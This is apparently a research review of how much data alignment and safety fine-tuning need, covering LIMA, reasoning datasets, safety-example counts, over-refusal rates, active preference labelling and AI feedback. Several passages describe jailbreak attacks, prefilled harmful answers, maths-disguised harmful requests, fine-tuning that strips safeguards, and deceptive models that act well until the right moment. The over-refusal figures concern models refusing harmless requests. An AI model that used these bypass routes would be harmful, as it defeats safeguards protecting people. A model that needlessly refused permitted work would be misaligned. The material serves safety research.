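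The post also argues on theoretical grounds that training on a small set of good answers can't rule out a deceptive character. Internet text includes the words of deceptive people, and a deceptive character may behave well until the right moment, so the good answers fit it as well as they fit an honest one. A commenter objected that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The post's author conceded that being safe 80% of the time might count, because Zhou and colleagues hadn't defined "sufficiently".

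That concession matters more than the theory, which applies to any finite set of examples and doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave. Another commenter pointed out that "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of answers are good, or that there is a 99.7% chance the model will always be safe. At the first standard, a service that handles a million sensitive requests would give 3,000 bad answers. LIMA's evidence concerns the quality of typical answers and falls far short of showing that a model meets either standard.

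### Style and ability

A later experiment showed why LIMA needed more objective tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand school maths problems. On a maths test, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's only 0.24%. Its judgments apparently reflected the chatty style and not the mistakes.

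Maths examples were, unsurprisingly, better for teaching maths. The judge's verdict is more damaging to LIMA, because Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as those judges agreed with one another. People may therefore share some of GPT-4's bias towards a confident style. But on questions that needed several steps of reasoning about facts, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

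Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting improved quickly and was nearly as good as it would get after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning continued to improve. They found that accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.19, and doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The researchers called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

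Both sides may be right about different levels of performance. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms in the hypothesis with a measurable quantity. They defined the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ and given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

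The program can contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples or changes to the model's weights, in compressed form. The hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Their results on school maths problems support it. Without adaptation, the pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to solve 72.2%. But reaching the best possible performance could take far more information. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving until its program reached about 6 gigabytes.

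These figures are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. The researchers measured maths, translation and instruction following, so the figures don't show how much information safety needs. But small datasets look least adequate when a task requires a very high score, as safety usually does.

It is also unclear whether safe behaviour is mostly a matter of style. Refusing an openly malicious request may take little more than the right kind of opening sentence, but when a tired parent's polite question hides a plan to drug a neighbour's dog, the model has to understand the situation and give the plan more weight than the question. LLaMA may well have learned enough in pretraining to do this, but 13 examples did not get it to use that knowledge reliably.

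*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes evidence that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and a version of the hypothesis in which safety training only slightly adjusts a model's decisions. It also notes that safety training remains vulnerable to malicious fine-tuning. If a small dataset can add a behaviour by slightly changing the model, another small dataset may be able to remove it.

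### Small datasets for reasoning

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended LIMA's approach to competition mathematics, where most people expected models to need much more training data. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 selected problems with detailed solutions, which raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model reached only 50.2% after training on a public set of 114,000 examples.

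Ye and colleagues then trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0%. The newer model had seen better mathematical data in pretraining, so this is good evidence that a small dataset works by drawing out abilities a model already has. They also compared training on different solutions to the same 500 problems, and the best-written set led to a score about 15 points higher than the worst.

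Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029 by quality, difficulty and variety. A Gemini model supplied the reasoning and answers. They compared their selection with others from the same pool:

| Training data | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples chosen by all three criteria | 50.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen mainly for variety | 26.7% |
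| All 59,000 | 53.3% |

The test has only 30 problems, so the full dataset's lead over the chosen thousand amounts to one problem. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set correct. The model seems to have learned how to work through a problem at length more than it learned particular facts or methods, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. *LIMR* (2025) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning, where training on a chosen subset of 1,389 problems matched or exceeded training on all 8,523.

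However, LIMO and s1 both started with an "Instruct" model that had already been extensively fine-tuned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that such training greatly reduces how much further information a model needs to perform well. The thousand examples in these experiments were the last step in a long process, whereas LIMA was fine-tuned only on its thousand examples.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the AIME problems by difficulty to find out what small datasets were teaching. Training on about 500 to 1,000 long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was enough to raise accuracy on medium problems from about 10% to 90%. The branch of mathematics the solutions covered made little difference. On hard problems, models trained on small datasets got only about 25% right. Accuracy on these problems rose with the logarithm of the dataset's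 size and levelled off at about 65%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish correctly only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish correctly 82% of the time. A small dataset can show the model what a long solution looks like, but making every step reliable may take much more training.

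Sun and colleagues also found that careful selection beat random selection by only about one percentage point, which seems to contradict s1. But the pools were different. Sun and colleagues had already removed incorrect solutions and used a teacher whose style worked well, so even their random examples were fairly good. The gap in s1 between chosen and random examples also amounts to just four problems.

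Larger datasets have produced further gains. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it outperformed copies trained on LIMO's examples or on an improved version of s1's. They also found that taking questions from the one or two best sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, so the variety that helped LIMA doesn't help every kind of training. A smaller model may need more examples than the 32-billion-parameter ones in the earlier studies, but the result rules out a thousand as a general limit on how many are useful.

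More training data also helps with agentic work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model solved 26.3% of a set of software problems after training on 31,600 examples and 39.7% after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. The problems test ability, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that a small set of advice can make an agent behave better. But a developer who wants an agent to be both capable and careful may need very different amounts of data for each.

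### What curation costs

Zhou and colleagues call the mental effort of writing LIMA's examples significant and "difficult to scale up". The 200 answers they wrote come to about 67,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 English words. If a researcher costs $100 an hour and needs 45 minutes to think of a prompt, write the answer and revise it, each example costs $75, as much as 13 of Llama 2's comparisons. A thousand would cost $75,000, slightly more than Anthropic paid its crowdworkers for nearly 39,000 red-team conversations.

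LIMA was cheaper than that because volunteers had already written three-quarters of its examples. A developer can't count on the same saving for safety data. Public forums have plenty of good answers about cooking and programming, but probably few good replies to someone who is planning a crime or hiding a harmful purpose.

The reasoning datasets needed less writing and more selection. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used models to remove the easy ones, and then examined the solutions together to decide what made a good one. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions before discarding 98% of them. Training on the remaining thousand took 7 hours of GPU time, compared with 394 for the full set. At $3 an hour, that would save about $1,160, but generating and filtering the full set still costs money. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments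 to find a good recipe.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of program length also leaves out these costs, because it counts the size of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A dataset can therefore contain very little information and still be expensive, just as the combination to a safe can be short and still take a long time to discover.

Testing adds more human work. Solaiman and Dennison collected three answers to each of 40 questions and had three people rate each answer, for a total of 360 ratings per model, or 4.5 per training example. Zhou and colleagues found that as LIMA's answers got better, it got worse at predicting unseen text, which is the usual automatic measure. They therefore had to choose the final version by hand, using another 50 prompts.

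Solaiman and Dennison describe their method as relatively low-cost, while *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) calls it costly in labour, time and money. Both descriptions are reasonable. Eighty answers cost very little compared with retraining GPT-3, but for each one people had to agree on a position, write it out carefully and check what the model learned from it. The positions came from two researchers' understanding of American and international law, so a developer who wants a model to suit other countries would have to repeat much of that work with people who know those countries.

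## How many safety examples are enough

LIMA's 13 safety examples were too few to make it reliable. In 2023 Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tried many more in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They rewrote harmful questions from Anthropic's red-team data as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, which gave them 2,483 demonstrations. According to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a small amount of this data made models much safer, but more than 2,000 examples made them refuse more harmless requests.

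Many later papers also report that a small number of examples is enough, but for different purposes. Some researchers teach safety to a model that has never had it, while others restore it in a model that lost it during training on something else. A developer may also want the model to be cautious with kinds of requests that the examples don't contain. A number that is ample for restoring safety may be far too small for teaching it or for handling unfamiliar requests.

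### Teaching a model with no safety training

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, mixed between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,483 examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They say they aimed to preserve safety, but the model they list is the pretrained version, which was not very safe to begin with. One test scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Another measured how often it gave unsafe answers to attacks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past safety training.

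| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Successful attacks, random examples | Successful attacks, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The first 250 random examples eliminated about three-quarters of the successful attacks, while the last 500 lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. The selected sets contained only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over different kinds of harm. 150 selected examples worked about as well as 200 random ones, but by 500 examples the advantage of selection was within the margin of error.

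The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data, but the second figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The 41% matches a result with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. With 50 random examples, plain Llama 3 had a harm score of 2.09, while Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant, scored 1.28. With 100 examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. The Instruct model was safer at both sizes and improved more from 50 to 100 examples.

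### What a plateau shows

Li and colleagues studied smaller safety training sets, of 600 to 1,800 examples. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 ordinary instructions, so that it could follow requests but had no safety training. They then trained it on examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of about 19,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They tested it on 2,000 other harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge and 500 harmless prompts that looked risky.

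| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Number out of 2,000 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 55 | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 37 | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 20 | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 17 | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 16 | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.2% |

The fall from 55 unsafe answers to 20 is too large to be chance. The fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance, because the 95% ranges for the true rates overlap, at about 0.7% to 1.5% and 0.4% to 1.2%. The researchers reasonably concluded that adding more of the same data beyond 1,000 examples did little for this model on this test.

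The remaining errors may also be too few for an automatic grader to count accurately. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared its automatic grader with human judgements of 200 answers. The grader disagreed with people on 14 answers, and in 13 of those it had marked a harmful answer as safe. Li and colleagues used a different grader, but a grader with a similar error rate couldn't reliably tell 0.7% from 1.0%.

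A plateau also doesn't show how the model will handle requests from elsewhere. In a separate experiment with the same training settings, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,200 random examples from TRIDENT-Core, a companion dataset. It then gave unsafe answers to 24.3% of the attacks in one outside collection and 19.7% in another. The training data was not identical, but these rates are more than 20 times the 0.85% measured on TRIDENT-Edge's own prompts after training on 1,200 examples. A developer who saw only the first curve might stop collecting data because that test no longer revealed many failures.

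### Refusing harmless requests

Later results only partly support the warning that too many safety examples cause over-refusal. Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmless prompts rose as they added examples, but Li and colleagues found that the rate barely changed. The proportion of safety data probably explains the difference. Pham and colleagues increased it from about 0.25% of the training mixture to 5%. Li and colleagues used only safety examples in their last stage of training, so adding more did not change the proportion in that stage.

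The steady 12% also understated the problem. Models trained only on safety examples refused about half of the harmless prompts in five outside tests of over-refusal. Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate in these experiments, so each training step changed the model more, and the data may not account for the whole increase. The table gives average results for the Llama model.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
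|---|---|---|---|
| Selected safety examples only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless but alarming requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Random part of TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| Random part of WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Using eight times as much of TRIDENT-Edge hardly changed either error rate, so the plateau also appeared on outside tests. But the full WildJailbreak set, which contains both attacks and harmless requests, gave clearly better results than a random sample of 2,400 examples from it. On a Qwen model, the full set reduced refusals of harmless prompts but left unsafe answers at about 10%. So even for one training method, there is no single number of examples beyond which more safety data stops helping.

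Li and colleagues call their half-and-half dataset "Less is Safer". The name is a little misleading, because a model trained on it gave unsafe answers about twice as often as one trained on the same number of random TRIDENT-Edge examples. The dataset's advantage is that the model trained on it refused about half as many harmless prompts.

A Gemini model wrote the harmless half by rewording ordinary requests until a safety filter flagged them, while another copy checked that they were still harmless. One of the researchers' example prompts was a parent's question about how to track a son's social media accounts. In the researchers' own tests, adding 1,200 such examples to 1,200 safety examples lowered refusals from 12.0% to 1.4%, and unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from adding harmless requests that look dangerous than from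 adding another thousand dangerous ones.

### Repairing a model that already recognises harm

The most striking low figure comes from *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies two versions of DeepSeek-R1 that write out their reasoning before they answer. It uses a simple classifier, trained on the models' internal state, to estimate how likely the model is to refuse at each point in the text. In many unsafe models, this refusal score stayed high throughout the reasoning and collapsed just before the answer. The models had apparently recognised that the request was harmful and then answered it anyway.

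The researchers ranked 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak by the size of this drop and kept the 700 with the largest.

| Training | JailbreakBench, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 19.0% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

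The paper calls the two sets' results comparable, and training on 700 examples did achieve most of the improvement. But harmful answers were two to six times as common after training on the 700 examples as after training on the full set. A developer who cares mainly about the last few failures would not consider the two equivalent. One of the tests also came from the same source as the training data. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed.

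Another of their experiments supports the idea that this was repair. Switching off about 3% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, reduced harmful answers to below 10% without any safety examples. That result would be hard to explain if the models had never learned to recognise harm.

A small number of bad examples can also do damage. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct separately on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total. Without safety examples, the models gave unsafe answers to 20.2% of harmful prompts on average. Random examples from the Aegis dataset reduced this to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%. The researchers blame low-quality examples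 in BeaverTails, which contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

Pham and colleagues' selection method aims for coverage of different harms, and Li and colleagues have a more detailed version of the same idea. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as biological weapons. They treated a feature as related to safety if it was active more often in safety data than in ordinary instructions. Then they repeatedly chose the prompt with the highest value of

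new safety features covered / number of words in the prompt

Dividing by length stops the method from filling the set with long prompts, which activate more features because they contain more words. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth, while a rambling 212-word request with a single harmful theme ranked 18,773rd. Choosing 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples this way reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 24.3% to 17.3% on one of the two outside collections of attacks and from 19.7% to 10.0% on the other. Grouping prompts by general similarity of meaning and sampling from each group did little better than random choice.

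Zhang and colleagues instead looked for examples that the particular model needed. They compared the model's answer to each harmful prompt with the safe answer in the dataset, and chose the prompts where the model's internal state was furthest from a refusal. This reduced the average rate of unsafe answers to 13.7% with BeaverTails and 4.3% with Aegis. With BeaverTails, one of Pham and colleagues' coverage methods left the rate at 27.9%, which was worse than adding no safety data. Covering every kind of harm is useful, but a developer also has to check that the model doesn't already handle those requests and that the answers are good.

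The order of training can matter as well. Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train three models from which other people had removed the safety training. Before training, they had each model answer every prompt and calculated

margin = similarity to the safe answer - similarity to the unsafe answer

Pairs with a high margin were easy, because the model already favored the safe answer. The researchers trained with direct preference optimization in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and introduced the harder pairs gradually within each stage. Harmful answers averaged 9.9% across three outside tests, compared with 23.5% when the pairs were in random order. However, the researchers also updated the reference model between stages. Simply sorting the pairs from easy to hard gave an average of about 19.3%, so order alone accounts for only part of the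 gain.

With this method, training on 75% of the data matched or beat ordinary training on all of it for both models tested. Half the data was enough for Llama but not for Qwen. On one test, Llama gave harmful answers to 6.0% of prompts after training on half the data, 4.4% after three-quarters and 5.4% after all of it. The figures for Qwen were 53.3%, 13.5% and 0.4%. These were single runs, but the difference between the models is very large. Llama had plateaued by the halfway point, while Qwen was still improving rapidly on data from the same source.

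### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

The superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which applies the idea behind LIMA to safety, is one possible explanation for why small sets can work. It holds that a pretrained model can already recognise most harmful requests and write refusals, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and when to answer. A few hundred examples might be enough to teach that choice, even though they could never describe every harm.

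Yin and colleagues' results fit this account well, as does an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models tested, training on the prompts the model had answered left fewer unsafe answers than training on those it had refused. The identical refusals contained no information about particular harms, so the models benefited from learning when to refuse.

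But safety training that mainly affects how an answer begins may be easy to bypass. Kumar and colleagues tested this by starting the models' answers with the first 20 tokens of a harmful one. After ordinary training, the models then produced harmful answers 34% to 60% of the time, well above their rates for direct requests. Training in stages lowered this to between 15% and 29%. It also made unsafe words less likely well beyond the start of an answer, so the effects of safety training need not be so concentrated in the opening words.

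Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Dialectics of Alignment* that seems to contradict the hypothesis. They fine-tuned a plain pretrained Mistral 7B model on 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4. Across four categories of harm, only 12% to 20% of the model's answers passed their safety check, about the same as before fine-tuning. When they trained on 8,000 answers, 71% to 79% passed.

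However, the check required answers to be relevant and useful as well as harmless, and the model trained on 800 answers often produced irrelevant text. It may have failed because it had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Li and colleagues taught their model to follow instructions with 52,000 examples before adding safety data, and Pham and colleagues mixed in 20,000 instruction examples. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues used the same number of safe examples in a different architecture, 73% of the answers passed. A small safety set may therefore be enough only when something else has already taught the model how to respond.

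### Later training and unfamiliar requests

Later fine-tuning can weaken or undo safety tuning, even when the new data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues saw this across several tasks, and the damage was usually much greater at a higher learning rate. Users may choose a higher rate anyway, because it often improved performance on their task. People can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of data. A developer's safety tests therefore apply only to the version tested, and anyone who fine-tunes it further has to test it again.

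In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety examples prevent this loss. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on school maths, with and without Bianchi and colleagues' 2,483 examples. On a test of short, direct requests for harmful help, the maths training raised unsafe answers from 2.75% to 11.0%. Adding the safety examples lowered the rate to 0.25%, but the test prompts closely resembled those examples in style.

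The researchers then had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that begin like maths problems and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party, then asks for a social media post inviting friends to a drunk-driving competition. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to between 0% and 4% of these prompts, depending on the format around the prompt. After fine-tuning on maths, the rate rose to between 22% and 41%. With the safety examples, it was still between 12% and 14%.

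So the safety examples helped with requests unlike them, but much less reliably. The test is small and deliberately difficult, because it hides the harmful request in the kind of text the model had just learned to answer. But a developer who adapts a model for a maths tutor, a bank or a clinic creates a similar situation. In one format, adding a written safety instruction when people used the model, but not during training, lowered the rate from 22% to 5% without any safety examples. Adding the examples as well lowered it only slightly further, to 4%.

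Kumar and colleagues studied unfamiliar requests more broadly by sorting their training and test prompts into categories of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the prompts in these rare categories and 16.5% of those in the others. Training in stages reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

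Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training data, or about 155 pairs, yet the harmful response rate in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Political campaigning was also rare, and its rate fell from 43.5% to 15.0%, a smaller proportional drop. Since the data included some examples of both categories, the experiment tests how well a few examples work, but it can't show what would happen with a kind of harm that the data left out completely.

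### Human judgement borrowed from larger datasets

Small safety sets often depend on much more human work than their size suggests. Bianchi and colleagues built their 2,483 examples from requests by Anthropic's paid red-teamers and answers from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Li and colleagues chose their 2,400 examples from two existing datasets with about 99,000 entries in total. A Gemini model then rewrote half of the 2,400, and the filter that tested the rewritten prompts had been trained on a large amount of safety data. The only new human labels Li and colleagues describe come from one specialist, who judged 200 of the rewritten prompts and found 91% suitable.

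Kumar and colleagues began with 92,840 comparisons from two public datasets of human preferences. They kept only the 10,931 in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. Many of the others compared two safe answers or two unsafe ones. If each comparison had cost a dollar to collect, each usable one would have cost about $8.50.

Even getting safety examples from a stronger model takes effort. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for safe and informative answers, it flatly refused about 75% of the time, so they had to keep asking.

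The clearest saving from using a small set is in computing time. Training on Li and colleagues' 2,400 examples took about one GPU-hour, compared with 289 for WildJailbreak under its original recipe, which also included general training data. At $3 an hour, that saves about $860, which is useful to a university group but wouldn't cover the cost of the thousands of examples from which the small set is chosen. A developer working in a language or on a kind of task with no large safety dataset would have to collect or generate those examples first.

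## Getting more from fewer human labels

A developer without a large safety dataset to select from has to save money while collecting the judgements. Some methods choose comparisons more carefully, so that the reward model learns more from each label. Others use a model to make the comparisons or write the prompts. These methods reduce different costs, but none of them necessarily extends the data to new subjects.

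### Asking about the most informative pairs

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues), which describes an algorithm that chooses which two answers a person should compare. The algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The usual method, which the paper uses as its baseline, collects every comparison from the starting model before training begins.

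For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, each with different random starting values, and each predicts which answer a person would prefer. The algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

variance of P(A preferred to B) across the 100 networks

If half the networks give answer A a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label for that pair would improve the reward model very little. One prompt in the paper was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

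Once the label arrives, the reward model learns from it, and then the language model learns from the reward model. For answer A compared with answer B, the language model's training signal is

P(A preferred to B) - 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes A more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The term ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Without it, the model improved for a while and then collapsed.

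With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new algorithm performed as well as the usual method did with 200,000. At the estimated price of Llama 2's comparisons, that would cut the cost from about $1.1 million to $113,000.

However, no person made these choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two answers, and the winner was drawn at random with odds set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The learning algorithm assumes the same formula, so the simulated annotators made the kind of random errors that it can average out. Real annotators also share some mistakes, such as preferring answers with broken web links. The simulator judged the finished models too, so a model could have scored higher by learning the simulator's quirks.

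The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n comparisons,

w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^(-b)

and projected that a million comparisons with the new algorithm would match a billion with the old one. They had tested only up to about 200,000. Going from a 10-fold gain at 20,000 comparisons to a 1,000-fold gain at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold. The 10-fold gain is therefore much better supported.

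The prompts covered general subjects such as writing, coding and maths, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save on safety data. Each comparison also used a different prompt, so a tenfold cut in labels is also a tenfold cut in labelled prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned self-harm, 200,000 comparisons would include about 200 such prompts, and 20,000 would include about 20. The algorithm chooses which answers to compare, but not which prompts to use. Asghari and colleagues leave choosing prompts, longer conversations and agents to future work. The algorithm also can't select an answer that the model never writes, so if all 16 replies to a disguised request miss its harmful purpose, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

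At 64 comparisons per update, collecting 20,000 comparisons takes more than 300 rounds, and training has to wait for the labels in each round. Vendors that deliver data once a week would be too slow, so a developer would need to keep annotators on hand throughout training or use larger batches and lose some of the benefit.

### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested several ways of choosing pairs of answers, and their result seems to conflict with DeepMind's. They had 30 open models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers and asked a large language model to judge them. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization. The table shows how much each score rose from its starting value, which was 0.506 for the language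 model and 0.290 for the reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

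For fine-tuning the language model, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labels was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 of these pairs to match the results of the full original dataset.

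The two studies can be reconciled because they used labelled pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the pairs they had labelled, and it can learn little from two similar answers. DeepMind used uncertain pairs mainly to improve the reward model. Its language model also learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, a pair with a large score gap that needed no human label. The pairs most worth labelling may therefore differ from those most useful for training the language model.

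The method in the last row of the table needed no labels because the researchers assumed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. That worked well for general ability but produced a poor reward model. The assumption would also be risky for safety, since the more capable model may give the more useful answer to a dangerous request. Choosing pairs with a large gap has a drawback for safety too, because a model that sees only excellent refusals beside flagrantly harmful answers may not learn where the boundary lies.

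*ActiveUltraFeedback* needs fewer labels but costs more in computing, since 30 models have to answer every prompt. That may be worthwhile when a chemist's judgement costs $17, but not when a crowdworker's costs 40 cents. Like DeepMind's algorithm, it doesn't choose the prompts.

### Having a model compare the answers

With AI feedback, a model compares or scores the replies, so no annotator has to be paid for those labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used it only for judgements about harm, replacing human labels with those of a model guided by 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses whichever of two replies is less harmful and more like what someone "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" would write. They kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

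The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers repeat this to get four revisions for each prompt, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the results.

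In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses between them according to one of the principles. This gave Anthropic 182,831 comparisons about harm. Each label was a probability instead of a simple choice, so the reward model could learn less from close cases than from clear ones. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

The resulting models were almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged them less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. But Anthropic collected those labels before it told its testers to prefer less evasive answers, so human labels collected under the new policy might have narrowed the gap.

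Models trained too much with this method became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most red-team replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Rewriting a principle and generating new labels is much easier than having annotators relabel 180,000 pairs.

Training needed fewer human labels, but people had still written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and the researchers used about 18,400 human comparisons to test 24 versions of the models. The range of subjects also depended heavily on what Anthropic's red-teamers had thought to ask.

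### What AI labels cost and how good they are

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared model and human labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, excluding setup and training. At those prices, labelling Anthropic's 182,831 pairs would cost about $11,000 with a model and $122,000 with people.

The researchers trained small PaLM 2 models on AI labels or human labels and had people evaluate the results. On summarising and helpful conversation, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. On conversations about harm, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

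The human labels in the harm test came from Anthropic's public dataset, in which the preferred answer is often poor, so the result shows that a model can improve on those labels but not that it can do better than carefully trained annotators. The evaluators rated only whether each answer was harmless, and a model could score higher by declining more requests.

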